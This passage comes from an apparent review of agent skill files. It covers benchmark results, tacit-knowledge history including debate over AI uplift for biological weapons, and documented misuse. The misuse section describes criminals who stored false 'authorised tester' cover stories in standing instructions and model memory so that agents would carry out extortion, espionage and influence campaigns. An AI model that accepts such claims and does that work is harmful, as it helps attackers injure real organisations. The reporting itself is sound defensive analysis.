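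However, the agents that wrote skill files could also still see their earlier tasks and feedback, so the files may not have caused the improvement. To test this, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in three of the fields with the same history and feedback but no way to write skill files. Agents that started afresh averaged 0.469, those with only the history 0.585, and those with both the history and skill files 0.582. The history improved scores, but on average writing skill files did not improve them further when agents could still see that history.

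The results behind the average differed by type of task. On questions with one exact answer, skill files did better than the history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, the history alone did better in five of six. A fixed procedure presumably helps when the output must have a precise form and gets in the way when the task calls for judgement. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also reports that files agents had learned to write could lower performance on open-ended tasks.

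The ability of the agent writing the playbook also matters. GPT-4o saved more files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. According to Guan and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to save notes on individual tasks instead of combining them into general procedures.

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, compared the two times of writing directly. Agents attempted 100 office, coding and data tasks without skill files, with files they had written beforehand, and with files they had written after a first attempt, using its grade and a summary of the trace. These are the results in nanobot, one of the two harnesses:

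| Model | No skill file | File written before trying | File written after a first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and GPT-5.4 mini did best with files written after a first run, but Qwen3.6-Plus did better with files written beforehand, and GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve. In the other harness, OpenClaw, no model reached 20% in any condition. Across both harnesses, a model's score fell below 2% in three cases, and in all three the model had produced no skill files. Something in the procedure seems to have failed, so DeepSeek's collapse probably has little to do with the quality of its advice.

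The small gains could easily be chance, since Peng and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. On four of the tasks, they also gave GPT-5.4 mini an empty skill file, and its score rose by 19.8 points, compared with 4.1 points with a real file written in advance. An empty file contains no know-how, so the rise must come from chance or some other feature of the set-up. The agents also used the files to repeat the task they had just done, which should be easier than using them on a new one. Writing and using the files took 2.5 to almost 5 times as many tokens as doing the task directly.

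Trace2Skill may have done so much better because it drew on 200 graded runs instead of one. Even with experience, agents write worse files than people do for many tasks. On the real-world tasks in *SkillLearnBench*, which agents can't reliably do without help, the best automatic method achieved about 45% of the improvement that human-written files did. Using a stronger model to write the files did not always help.

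### When a skill file makes things worse

In SkillsBench, human-written skill files lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by 7.4 points at most. In the February version, the rate fell by 39.3 points on one task that models already did well, where the skill files gave conflicting guidance. Li and colleagues found that harmful files tended to prescribe one correct but elaborate method, with no indication of when a simpler one would do.

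Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They took tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, added similar skill files from public sites, and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with different files or none. When a run with one file failed and a comparison run succeeded, they read both traces to see where the two diverged. They confirmed 125 such failures, along with 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but a skill file made it use more tokens and more time than the comparison run, and more than twice as much of at least one.

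In 86 of the 125 failures, the skill file was on the right topic but led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. For example, one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100. In another, the agent had to make several settings adjustable, and it left out one that was missing from the file's example because it had treated the example as a complete list of requirements. Another 24 failures came from saving work in the wrong place, often because the agent followed a usual folder layout instead of the path in the task. Only two came from loading a file meant for another kind of job.

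Most of the expensive runs involved unnecessary work. In 67 of the 182, the agent tested or debugged far more than the task required, often because the file contained a long checklist. The file's length was the main cause in only 43 cases.

These counts don't show how often skill files do harm, because Dong and colleagues went looking for failures. Only 38 of the 125 failed runs had a successful comparison run with no skill file. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different file, so the first file was worse than an alternative but not necessarily worse than having no file. Still, screening skill files for whether they match the topic of the task would have caught almost none of these failures.

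### One file, different readers

Whether a file helps also depends on which model uses it. In the spreadsheet test, Anthropic's file raised the larger Qwen model's score from 27.7% to 48.3% but cut the smaller one's from 19.0% to 9.7%.

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording alone could have such an effect. The researchers wrote the same advice at three levels of detail and gave it to four Qwen3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, in a text-based simulation of household chores. The smallest model did best with the medium version and the two largest with the most detailed. The model with 8 billion weights did best with no advice, succeeding on 32.1% of tasks. Its traces showed that it usually solved tasks with short, direct sequences of actions, and that the advice made it explore and deliberate too much. The best level of detail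 also varied among Google's Gemma 3 models.

Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model repeatedly rewrite the advice for each model that would use it, keeping the versions that worked best in trials. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 57.9%. The rewriting also changed what the advice covered, in response to the model's failures, so the improvement is not due to wording alone. The result shows that this model could benefit from written advice, even though all three general versions had worsened its performance.

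### Which playbooks travel

Several files have worked well for models that did not write them. Ni and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise Anthropic's Excel file using traces from Qwen, and the larger Qwen model then scored 68.0% on the spreadsheet problems, compared with 48.3% using the original. Revisions based on either Qwen model's traces helped both models, including the smaller one, which the original file had harmed. Chettupalli and Dingari tested three published skill files by other authors on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and all three helped both models. Unexpectedly, a file they had written to do harm slightly improved Nemotron's results on a set of mathematics tasks.

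Short files that supply missing details seem to transfer best between agents. Across the 18 combinations in SkillsBench, files of compact or standard length added about 20 points on average, while the longest added 0.7, although only five tasks had files that long. The files for the ten tasks that improved most typically contained working scripts with tested settings, quirks of a data source, or the exact output format required. A capable agent can use such details immediately but would struggle to guess them. A long prescribed method is riskier because it may replace a method that already suits the model.

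An agent using a playbook still has to be able to do the rest of the work. The larger Qwen model scored 81.4% on the table questions with the file produced from the smaller model's practice, while the smaller model scored only 32.8% with the same file. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest score without skill files, 16.0%, and gained the least from them, 4.1 points. But a model's score without the files does not reliably predict its gain. GLM 5.1 started at 32.7% and gained 25.7 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 started at 45.7% and gained 8.4.

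How much skill files help also depends on the harness. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With the same skill files in both, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. An agent's score without skill files therefore gives only a rough idea of what it could do with a good playbook.

Skill files can partly make up for a model's lack of ability. With them, MiniMax M2.7 succeeded on 34.9% of the SkillsBench tasks, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them. But GLM 5.1 gained more from the files, reaching 58.4% and widening its lead over MiniMax M2.7 from 14.6 percentage points to 23.5.

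## How much of an expert's skill can be put into words?

The skill files that transferred best between agents supplied details that a capable reader could use immediately. For harder or more physical work, a text may need to convey far more, and scholars disagree about whether it can. Sociologists who have studied laboratories and weapons programmes argue that written instructions leave out so much that people often can't work from them. Others reply that experts could write down most of what is missing, and that a determined person can work out the rest.

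### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, and laboratories elsewhere tried to build their own. Harry Collins, who much later worked out his three kinds of tacit knowledge, was then a sociology student looking for a topic. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each (Collins, 1974, *The TEA Set*). He later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because nobody could dispute whether one worked. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke.

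Papers on the laser were appearing steadily, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a transfer of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

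Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists would answer visitors' questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

In other cases the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory that had the laser working shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to do this and found it impossible. But a third had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

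The wiring caused a similar problem. Collins told Physics Today that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

This study has become a standard example of what text can't carry, but most of the obstacles in it are what Collins later called relational. The rule about the wire fits in one sentence, and nobody had written it down because nobody had realised that it needed saying. The study shows that the papers available in 1971 were not enough, but it doesn't show that no paper could have been. Collins was careful about this distinction and mentioned a newer article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory was building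 a laser from that article, though its first step was to phone the authors and ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

Phone calls also carry only words, so some of what passed between these laboratories could be put into words, as long as the speaker had built the laser and the listener could ask questions.

Like Polanyi, Collins held that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation, but no list of rules tells a pupil when one *x* means the same as another. Collins was probably right, but such unstated rules seldom stop a trained person from following instructions, because people in the same field have already learned most of them. He conceded that his case suited his argument unusually well. The laser was so new that scientists had learned little of the relevant know-how in their training.

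### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

If part of a skill exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons, the technology that people most often call impossible to uninvent. They argued that if design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of it, even with the surviving documents.

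A later version of the study, a chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, presents three bodies of evidence. The first is the wartime American atomic bomb project. Some of its physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the nuclear material, and an early plan for Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Some of the growth came from moving other work to the site, but much of it was to deal with engineering problems that the physicists had taken for simple practical matters.

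The second body of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the 1990s, designers could simulate explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers.

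The third is the record of countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, Stalin's full support and a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, and its design ended up noticeably different.

This third part is the hardest to interpret. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war, which would have been slow however much the builders knew. The British case fits a simple version of the theory badly, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought their experience home. The skill may have been spread among thousands of people, so that no small group had all of it. Or building the necessary industry may take years whatever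 its builders know.

An American experiment points the other way. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, though only on paper. The experiment suggests that trained physicists could recover the theory from open sources, but it did not test the engineering, which had taken most of the effort at Los Alamos.

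MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give three reasons for caution. People in later programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is, they can acquire some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or other military work, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude weapon. Five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons by the time they wrote, so although missing know-how may have slowed those programmes, it did not stop them.

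### Biological weapons programmes that had the documents

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), extended this argument to biology. Both objected to threat assessments that count documents, equipment and materials but give little attention to skills and to how a programme organises its people. One of Ouagrham-Gormley's cases was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had money and scientifically trained members but failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

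Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs). Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute developed it and sent extensive written procedures and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make it work until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the procedure to local conditions then took another three years. The effort took five years in total, and the result differed from the original.

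The Soviet case is stronger evidence than the laser study in one respect. The laser builders often had rivals who withheld details, whereas here a single government wanted the transfer to succeed and had every reason to supply complete documents, which still were not enough. However, the three years of adaptation may reflect something other than tacit knowledge in the usual sense. Nobody at the institute could have written down how the procedure would behave in a plant where it had never been tried, so the staff had to find out by experiment.

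Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may be unaware of it and may be able to pass it on only by working alongside someone else. Some belongs to a team, goes beyond what the members know individually, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits and in how it divides its work. No individual holds all of this organisational knowledge, and it is hard to build up in secret programmes because the need to avoid detection interferes with learning.

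In her view, AI supplies more explicit instructions, which such programmes already had. She cites experiments in which AI-generated procedures contained critical errors, and a novice can't tell when instructions are wrong. Even correct instructions don't give a novice laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust to local conditions. The point about errors may soon be out of date, since models have improved a great deal in the past two years, but her points about skill and adaptation don't depend on models making mistakes.

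A more serious difficulty is that her historical cases involve fixed documents. Staff at the plant in Kazakhstan could not ask their written procedures why a batch had failed, which is partly why they needed visitors. A language model can respond to a description of what went wrong, but the laser study gives reason to doubt that its answers would be good. In laboratory work, a model resembles the go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

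### The case that the barrier is overrated

The most direct challenge comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND. They argue that safety assessments are wrong to treat the need for tacit knowledge as a reassuring barrier to building biological weapons. They define tacit knowledge as relevant knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so anything someone puts into words is no longer tacit. They then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each in words. They conclude that it mostly could. A University of Virginia blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), gives a sympathetic account of their argument.

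Brent and McKelvey's case study is the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no scientific training, but made his own explosives after learning from material on the internet. They consider what he did more complex than much laboratory work in biology. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task involving a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they also say that existing tests overlook how much AI could help people who already have some skill.

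The case study disproves the claim that dangerous technical work always requires formal training or a teacher. It can't show how often someone like its subject would succeed, because people who try and fail rarely leave such a full record. It also comes from chemistry, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley stresses how easily handling and surroundings can spoil biological material. A measure of how complex the steps are would not capture that difficulty.

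His success took practice as well as reading, and practice is how people acquire tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that he had to choose among alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. The internet took the place of a teacher, but he still had to do the learning himself. His case weakens the argument that the need for a teacher is a barrier, but it does not show that the skill was in the text.

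The model conversations have a similar limit, because Brent and McKelvey assessed whether the guidance was accurate and nobody had to carry it out. An expert reading instructions fills in what is missing, often without noticing, which is how the laser papers came to omit the length of a wire.

Ouagrham-Gormley answers the kind of argument Brent and McKelvey make, though she does not name them. She objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge narrowly, as tips that experts could put into words if asked. She agrees that some of it is like that, but argues that people can't describe what they do unconsciously and that nobody can interview a team that no longer exists.

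Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means whatever was missing when an attempt failed, then no result can count against its importance, because anyone who succeeds is assumed to have had it. The narrower, factual question is how much practice a reader still needs once they have good instructions and someone to answer questions, and whether they will get through it. Historical cases can't settle this, because none of them involved a source that could answer questions at any hour. Trials with human volunteers can come closer to settling it.

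The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### What changes when the expert is an agent

All of these cases involve people teaching people. Much of the problem goes away when an agent does a job on a computer, because the agent leaves a full trace. The laser builders could not say which of their habits mattered, and many of those habits left no record. If an agent had built the laser's digital equivalent, the log would include the length of the wire.

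An agent is also a better informant than the go-between in the laser study, because it has done the job that its playbook describes. Human designers retire, and their skills fade without practice, but a model keeps its skill as long as someone has a copy of its weights, even if a company withdraws the model.

However, an agent can still mistake an unnecessary step for an essential one, just as the laser builders believed the electrodes had to be precisely machined. Ni and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model that read only the log of a failed run often misidentified the cause. On a computer, checking is usually easy, because another agent can repeat the job without the doubtful step and see whether anything breaks. In a laboratory, the same check could take weeks and use up expensive materials.

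How much a playbook needs to spell out depends on who will read it. Written instructions fail between people when the writer leaves out something the reader doesn't know. If an agent writes a playbook for another copy of the same model, both copies already have everything the model learned in training. The playbook only needs to include what the first copy learned during its run, such as an odd file format or a setting that causes an error. A different model may lack some of the background, which helps explain why the weaker of Ni and colleagues' two models benefited so much less from the same spreadsheet file. A human novice may lack still more, so a playbook that is complete for another copy of the model can still leave out much of what a person needs.

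Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge show where the gaps are likely to be:

| Kind | Work on a computer | Work in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Relational (people could write it down but haven't) | Quirks of programs, undocumented settings, the location of files. Most of it turns up in a trace. | Quirks of equipment, the layout of rooms, earlier mistakes. Someone has to notice and record them. |
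| Somatic (the body has to learn it) | Almost none for an agent. | Steady hands, touch, timing. Text can describe a movement, but the learner still has to practise it. |
| Collective (a community shares it) | What colleagues or clients accept as clear, tidy or finished. | What counts as good data, or as a run to discard. |

Collective tacit knowledge, the unwritten rules of a community, is the least certain case. Language models have picked up many of these rules by training on what members wrote, without making them explicit. An agent can therefore act on rules that it can't put into a playbook. This is consistent with the tests in which skill files helped with exact answers but did little for open-ended work, which depends more on what people will accept. Models learn these rules best from communities that write a lot, such as programmers, and less well from a single office or laboratory,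 whose habits may not appear in any document.

### What a laboratory notebook can carry

Scientists' laboratory notebooks record doubts and second thoughts that published papers leave out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Notes2Skills*, turned such notes into skill files. They claim to capture only the judgement visible in the text, such as how a scientist qualifies a measurement, and not expertise that the scientist never recorded.

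Even what an expert has written down is hard to transfer faithfully. An expert may write in a notebook that a reading dropped, then that they are not sure the reading is reliable, then that it would be worth trying something different next time. An agent that treats all three remarks as instructions will act on a doubt as if it were a decision. Liu and colleagues call this "uncertainty laundering"; the opposite error is to treat a firm instruction as an opinion. Their system labels each relevant remark as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, and an ordinary program then copies it into the skill file with its label and original wording. The label limits what an agent may do. When a remark is labelled a judgement, for instance, the agent normally keeps the data and asks a person to review it.

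In the main test, an agent used these files to decide what to do with 48 instrument recordings from three laboratory sessions. It could keep a recording, flag it for review, cut it short, discard it or change how sensitively the software looked for events. When people had checked the labels, the agent made the same decision as the experts on 44 of the 48 recordings. When a model had to find and label the remarks itself, the agent matched the experts on 31. An agent that flagged every recording for review would have matched them on 38.

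The model's main mistake was extracting instructions that the scientist had not given. In one session, only about a third of the instructions it extracted were real. So the format can preserve a scientist's judgement reasonably well, but in this test a person still had to identify that judgement. Three sessions are also too few to say how the system would do in other laboratories. And although the notes came from laboratory benches, the test concerned decisions about data files and did not involve anyone handling a sample.

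### What scientists think text leaves out

For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in laboratories or in the field, in subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. Most used AI mainly at a desk, for programming, planning and writing. The scientists said they used it little elsewhere because mistakes in an experiment can have too serious consequences, gloves and clean rooms make devices hard to use, and they did not think AI could match what experienced people know.

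The first reason, a neuroscientist explained, is that an operation on a laboratory rat can take eight hours and follows months of training, so one piece of bad advice could waste all of that work. This also makes playbooks harder to develop for such work. The spreadsheet agent improved its file by failing at many problems that were easy to repeat, but a laboratory can't risk that many failures.

The scientists gave varied examples of irreplaceable know-how, all of which would be hard to capture in text. A primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight, which is close to Polanyi's example of recognizing a familiar face. A robotics researcher could not get useful help with a faulty robot because she couldn't find the words for how it was moving. A fusion scientist said that data often have no clear right or wrong, and that deciding what is acceptable takes an expert.

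Others are more ordinary. A biochemist said that AI could not plan a whole experiment for her because it lacked information about how the rooms and work stations in her laboratory fitted together. Someone could write that down in an afternoon. Ten of the 12 described difficulty remembering expertise or passing it on, for reasons that included binders nobody read and a dislike of writing things up afterwards. One called the result "tribal knowledge." Much of it is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

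These are opinions about AI, not tests of it, and the group was small. Hou and colleagues note that many participants were early in their careers, and that those who agreed to take part were probably more open to AI than most. The researchers also could not watch the delicate work itself, so participants had to describe and act out what they normally do. People may leave out the same things in such a demonstration as in a written procedure.

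When Hou and colleagues asked the scientists to imagine an ideal assistant, one popular idea was a system that would record know-how as the work happened. A biochemist wanted it to note her mistakes and warn the next person who reached the same step, which would be a laboratory version of the gotchas in a skill file. A camera and a microphone could produce something like an agent's trace of laboratory work, and more of its relational knowledge would then be written down. Some knowledge would still be missed. Fusion researchers, for example, handle tiny fuel capsules partly by touch, and Hou and colleagues doubt that video could capture how a capsule feels when something is wrong.

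Machines can replace some physical skill. A program can store and repeat the commands that make a robotic arm measure out a liquid, so the task doesn't require a steady hand. But Hou and colleagues describe such arms as expensive, inflexible and mostly confined to large-scale industrial production, while most academic laboratories still do these jobs by hand. Using a playbook for laboratory work therefore still requires trained hands, or the time and materials to train them.

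## Where have playbooks appeared in real misuse?

Most published evidence of playbooks in misuse comes from work done on computers, such as hacking, propaganda and surveillance. Since 2025, AI providers and security researchers have found standing instructions, skill files and manuals in some of these operations. People wrote many of these files, sometimes with a model's help. There is much less evidence of agents learning a procedure from their own runs and writing it down for reuse. Nobody has measured how much difference the files made.

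### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

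The criminal kept standing instructions for Claude Code in a file named CLAUDE.md. Unlike a skill file, which loads only when needed, this file loaded in every interaction. It set out the criminal's preferred methods, a way of ranking targets, a checklist for each new network and a cover story that the criminal was an authorised security tester.

Only part of such a file is know-how. The cover story contained nothing about how to do the work, and was presumably included to make the agent willing to do it. The methods and the checklist are closer to a playbook, because they let the agent approach each new victim in a standard way.

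Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide," and Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. The file probably made Claude's work more consistent without adding much skill, since the model already had most of what it needed. This would fit with *Demystifying Agent Skills*, which found that skill files mostly help an agent follow a procedure consistently and seldom supply a missing fact.

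Anthropic attributes the instructions to the criminal. It does not say whether a model helped to draft them.

### Skill files and campaign memory

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included hacking, propaganda, biological misuse and distillation. In several of them, reusable files played a larger part than they had in the extortion case.

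One case was an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, which Anthropic links to a known Russian group. Agents prepared and sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator chose the targets, but in this part of the campaign stepped in mainly to refine the skill files that controlled the work.

The operator in this case worked mainly on the procedure, which the agents then carried out, whereas the criminal in the extortion case gave the agent general preferences and left it to work out the rest. Anthropic reports that a person edited the skill files but doesn't say who wrote the first versions.

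In another case, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and used agents to search for unknown flaws in security products. They kept what Anthropic calls persistent campaign memory, so that an agent could resume a campaign with everything learned so far. It held lists of targets, stolen passwords and the state of each intrusion, along with standing instructions, which were the only part that recorded procedure.

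The group also had a skill file for one step of its research, but Anthropic does not say who wrote it. When looking for flaws, an agent drew on a knowledge base that it had curated over time. This knowledge base is the closest thing in Anthropic's hacking cases to a playbook written by an agent from its own experience. But Anthropic gives few details of its contents, which may have been facts about past flaws rather than procedures. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

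An appendix to the report lists skills that threat actors developed for their AI workflows. "Developed" could mean that a person wrote the file by hand or that an agent drafted it on request.

### Doctrine files, manuals and a course

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine of them and notes that such operations are relying more on stored files and less on individual prompts. Some actors kept their political line in text files and reused these almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others kept lists of banned words or shared files of approved sources. With a central set of files, the people producing the content did not have to coordinate or even know each other.

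Anthropic attributes one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In it, a single actor ran an AI persona whose setup included a master doctrine file, which gave Claude the same mission in every session. Anthropic describes the doctrine files as the actor's own and made in advance, so a person seems to have written this playbook.

A network aligned with an Iranian opposition group used a shared agent platform where each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Members updated the files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session. One member loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace but does not say who wrote it.

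Sometimes Claude helped write instructions for people. Actors working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used it to write guidebooks for running their operations. A Chinese state security bureau used it to turn a daily reporting routine into a manual for the rest of the bureau. Another surveillance operation in China, probably run by a contractor, used Claude to produce an operating manual and tracked the manual's versions.

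These manuals are the clearest sign in the report that people are passing know-how to one another as text. An official who had never used an agent for this work could follow a colleague's routine. The official would mostly learn how to get a model to write reports in the bureau's format, a skill that is useful to the bureau but not rare.

One influence actor was building a course to teach the workflow to others. Anthropic mentions this in a single sentence, without identifying the actor or saying whether a model helped with the material. If the actor thought learners needed a course, the files alone may not have been enough.

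Much of the know-how behind this misuse is ordinary marketing. In Kenya, one person used a template to have Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 political posts that were meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens. They used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

The Kenyan posts reached no real audience, according to Anthropic, and most of the content from the nine operations drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the most people where state media broadcast it. A doctrine file can keep hundreds of posts on message, but it cannot provide an audience that trusts the source. Anthropic also shut down several operations before they could build an audience, so their poor results may partly reflect how early it found them.

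### Who wrote the files?

Providers see what passes through their own models, while Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, has examined what agents leave behind on attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a collection of prompt logs and related files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Biasini told the news site Axios that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

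Talos found the same kinds of file as Anthropic did. A French-speaking operator who stole passwords and other credentials had written a standing instruction file for the agent. Some of its rules would suit any software project, such as doing research before writing code and recording every invalid result. A Russian-speaking fraudster had saved a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

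A Spanish-speaking attacker went further and gave an agent its own identity, memory and methodology in a set of files. The attacker first guided the agent through several attempts. Once they had settled on a method, the agent worked through a list of targets by itself and kept a diary. The methodology therefore came at least partly from practice, although Biasini does not say whether the attacker or the agent wrote it down.

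Talos also recovered a toolkit for running intrusions unattended, with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks. Biasini does not say who wrote the playbooks, but says agents could improve such toolkits by analysing their own logs. That would be the full cycle of running, judging and rewriting that researchers have built for harmless tasks. Biasini gives this possibility as a reason to expect more of these toolkits, and does not claim that Talos has seen it happen.

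The table sets out what Anthropic and Talos report about authorship.

| Case | Reusable text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Standing instructions | The criminal; a model's help not stated |
| Russian espionage | Skill files | A person edited them; original author not stated |
| Chinese-speaking intrusion group | Standing instructions, one skill file | Not stated |
| Chinese-speaking intrusion group | Knowledge base | The agent curated it |
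| Emirati influence operation | Doctrine files | The actor |
| Iranian opposition network | Shared memory files | Members updated them |
| Iranian opposition network | Common playbook | Not stated |
| Iranian state institutions | Guidebooks | People, using Claude |
| Chinese security bureau | Manual for colleagues | People, using Claude |
| Unnamed influence actor | Course | The actor; a model's help not stated |
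| French-speaking credential thief | Standing instructions | The operator |
| Spanish-speaking attacker | Identity, memory and methodology files | The attacker set them up; a model's help not stated |
| Unattended intrusion toolkit | 15 playbooks | Not stated |

People wrote or commissioned most of the files whose origin is known. The knowledge base is the only one that Anthropic or Talos clearly attributes to an agent working from its own experience. But agents may also have written some of the unattributed files, since a file that an agent drafted looks much like one that a person typed.

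### Do attackers still need skill?

The two organisations draw nearly opposite conclusions about the people behind these files. Anthropic writes in a heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps and how much harm results.

Anthropic's main evidence is that very different attackers now run similar campaigns. A political activist using stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained attacks on many victims at once. Anthropic argues that this would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The activist, who worked alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations. In *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, CyberScoop interpreted the report to mean that AI has removed state hackers'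 skill advantage over lone criminals.

In other cases in the report, AI supplied a particular skill that the user lacked. One operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to run a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect over several days. A lone consultant used Claude in place of a software team to build a national surveillance system.

But several of these people already had relevant experience. According to Anthropic, one of the two students behind what CyberScoop's summary calls an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. In the report's four cases of weapons development, the actors already had expertise in the hardware and used Claude to write software for it. These cases fit Biasini's conclusion at least as well as Anthropic's.

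Biasini's examples show that existing skill matters. One operator ran a bulk email business and understood email well but had little programming skill. The agent built and maintained the whole system. Throughout the logged period, the system failed a check that email providers use to verify senders, and the agent spent much of its time on faults its earlier changes had caused. The operator knew enough to doubt a report of 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, but had to ask the agent to find out what was wrong.

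Attackers with less knowledge contributed even less. One person looking for software flaws to report for money kept telling the model to "be creative" and try harder, without suggesting where to look. A junior security tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. Axios reports that beginners could often produce a tool for an attack but struggled to get further with it.

The French-speaking credential thief is harder to classify. Talos rated this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator, who could assemble a large list of targets and organise the collected data. The code had many faults, including features that did not work as described. With 9,180 targets on the list, even unreliable code was enough to do real damage, and the system collected data from 54 of them.

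Anthropic can see an attacker's work with Claude while the attack is still developing. But it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and says they are not typical. A collection like this can show that people with limited skill sometimes carry out sophisticated attacks, but not how often, because it leaves out most of the people who tried and failed. Anthropic also did not observe the same attackers working without AI, so its statement about what the campaigns would once have required is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

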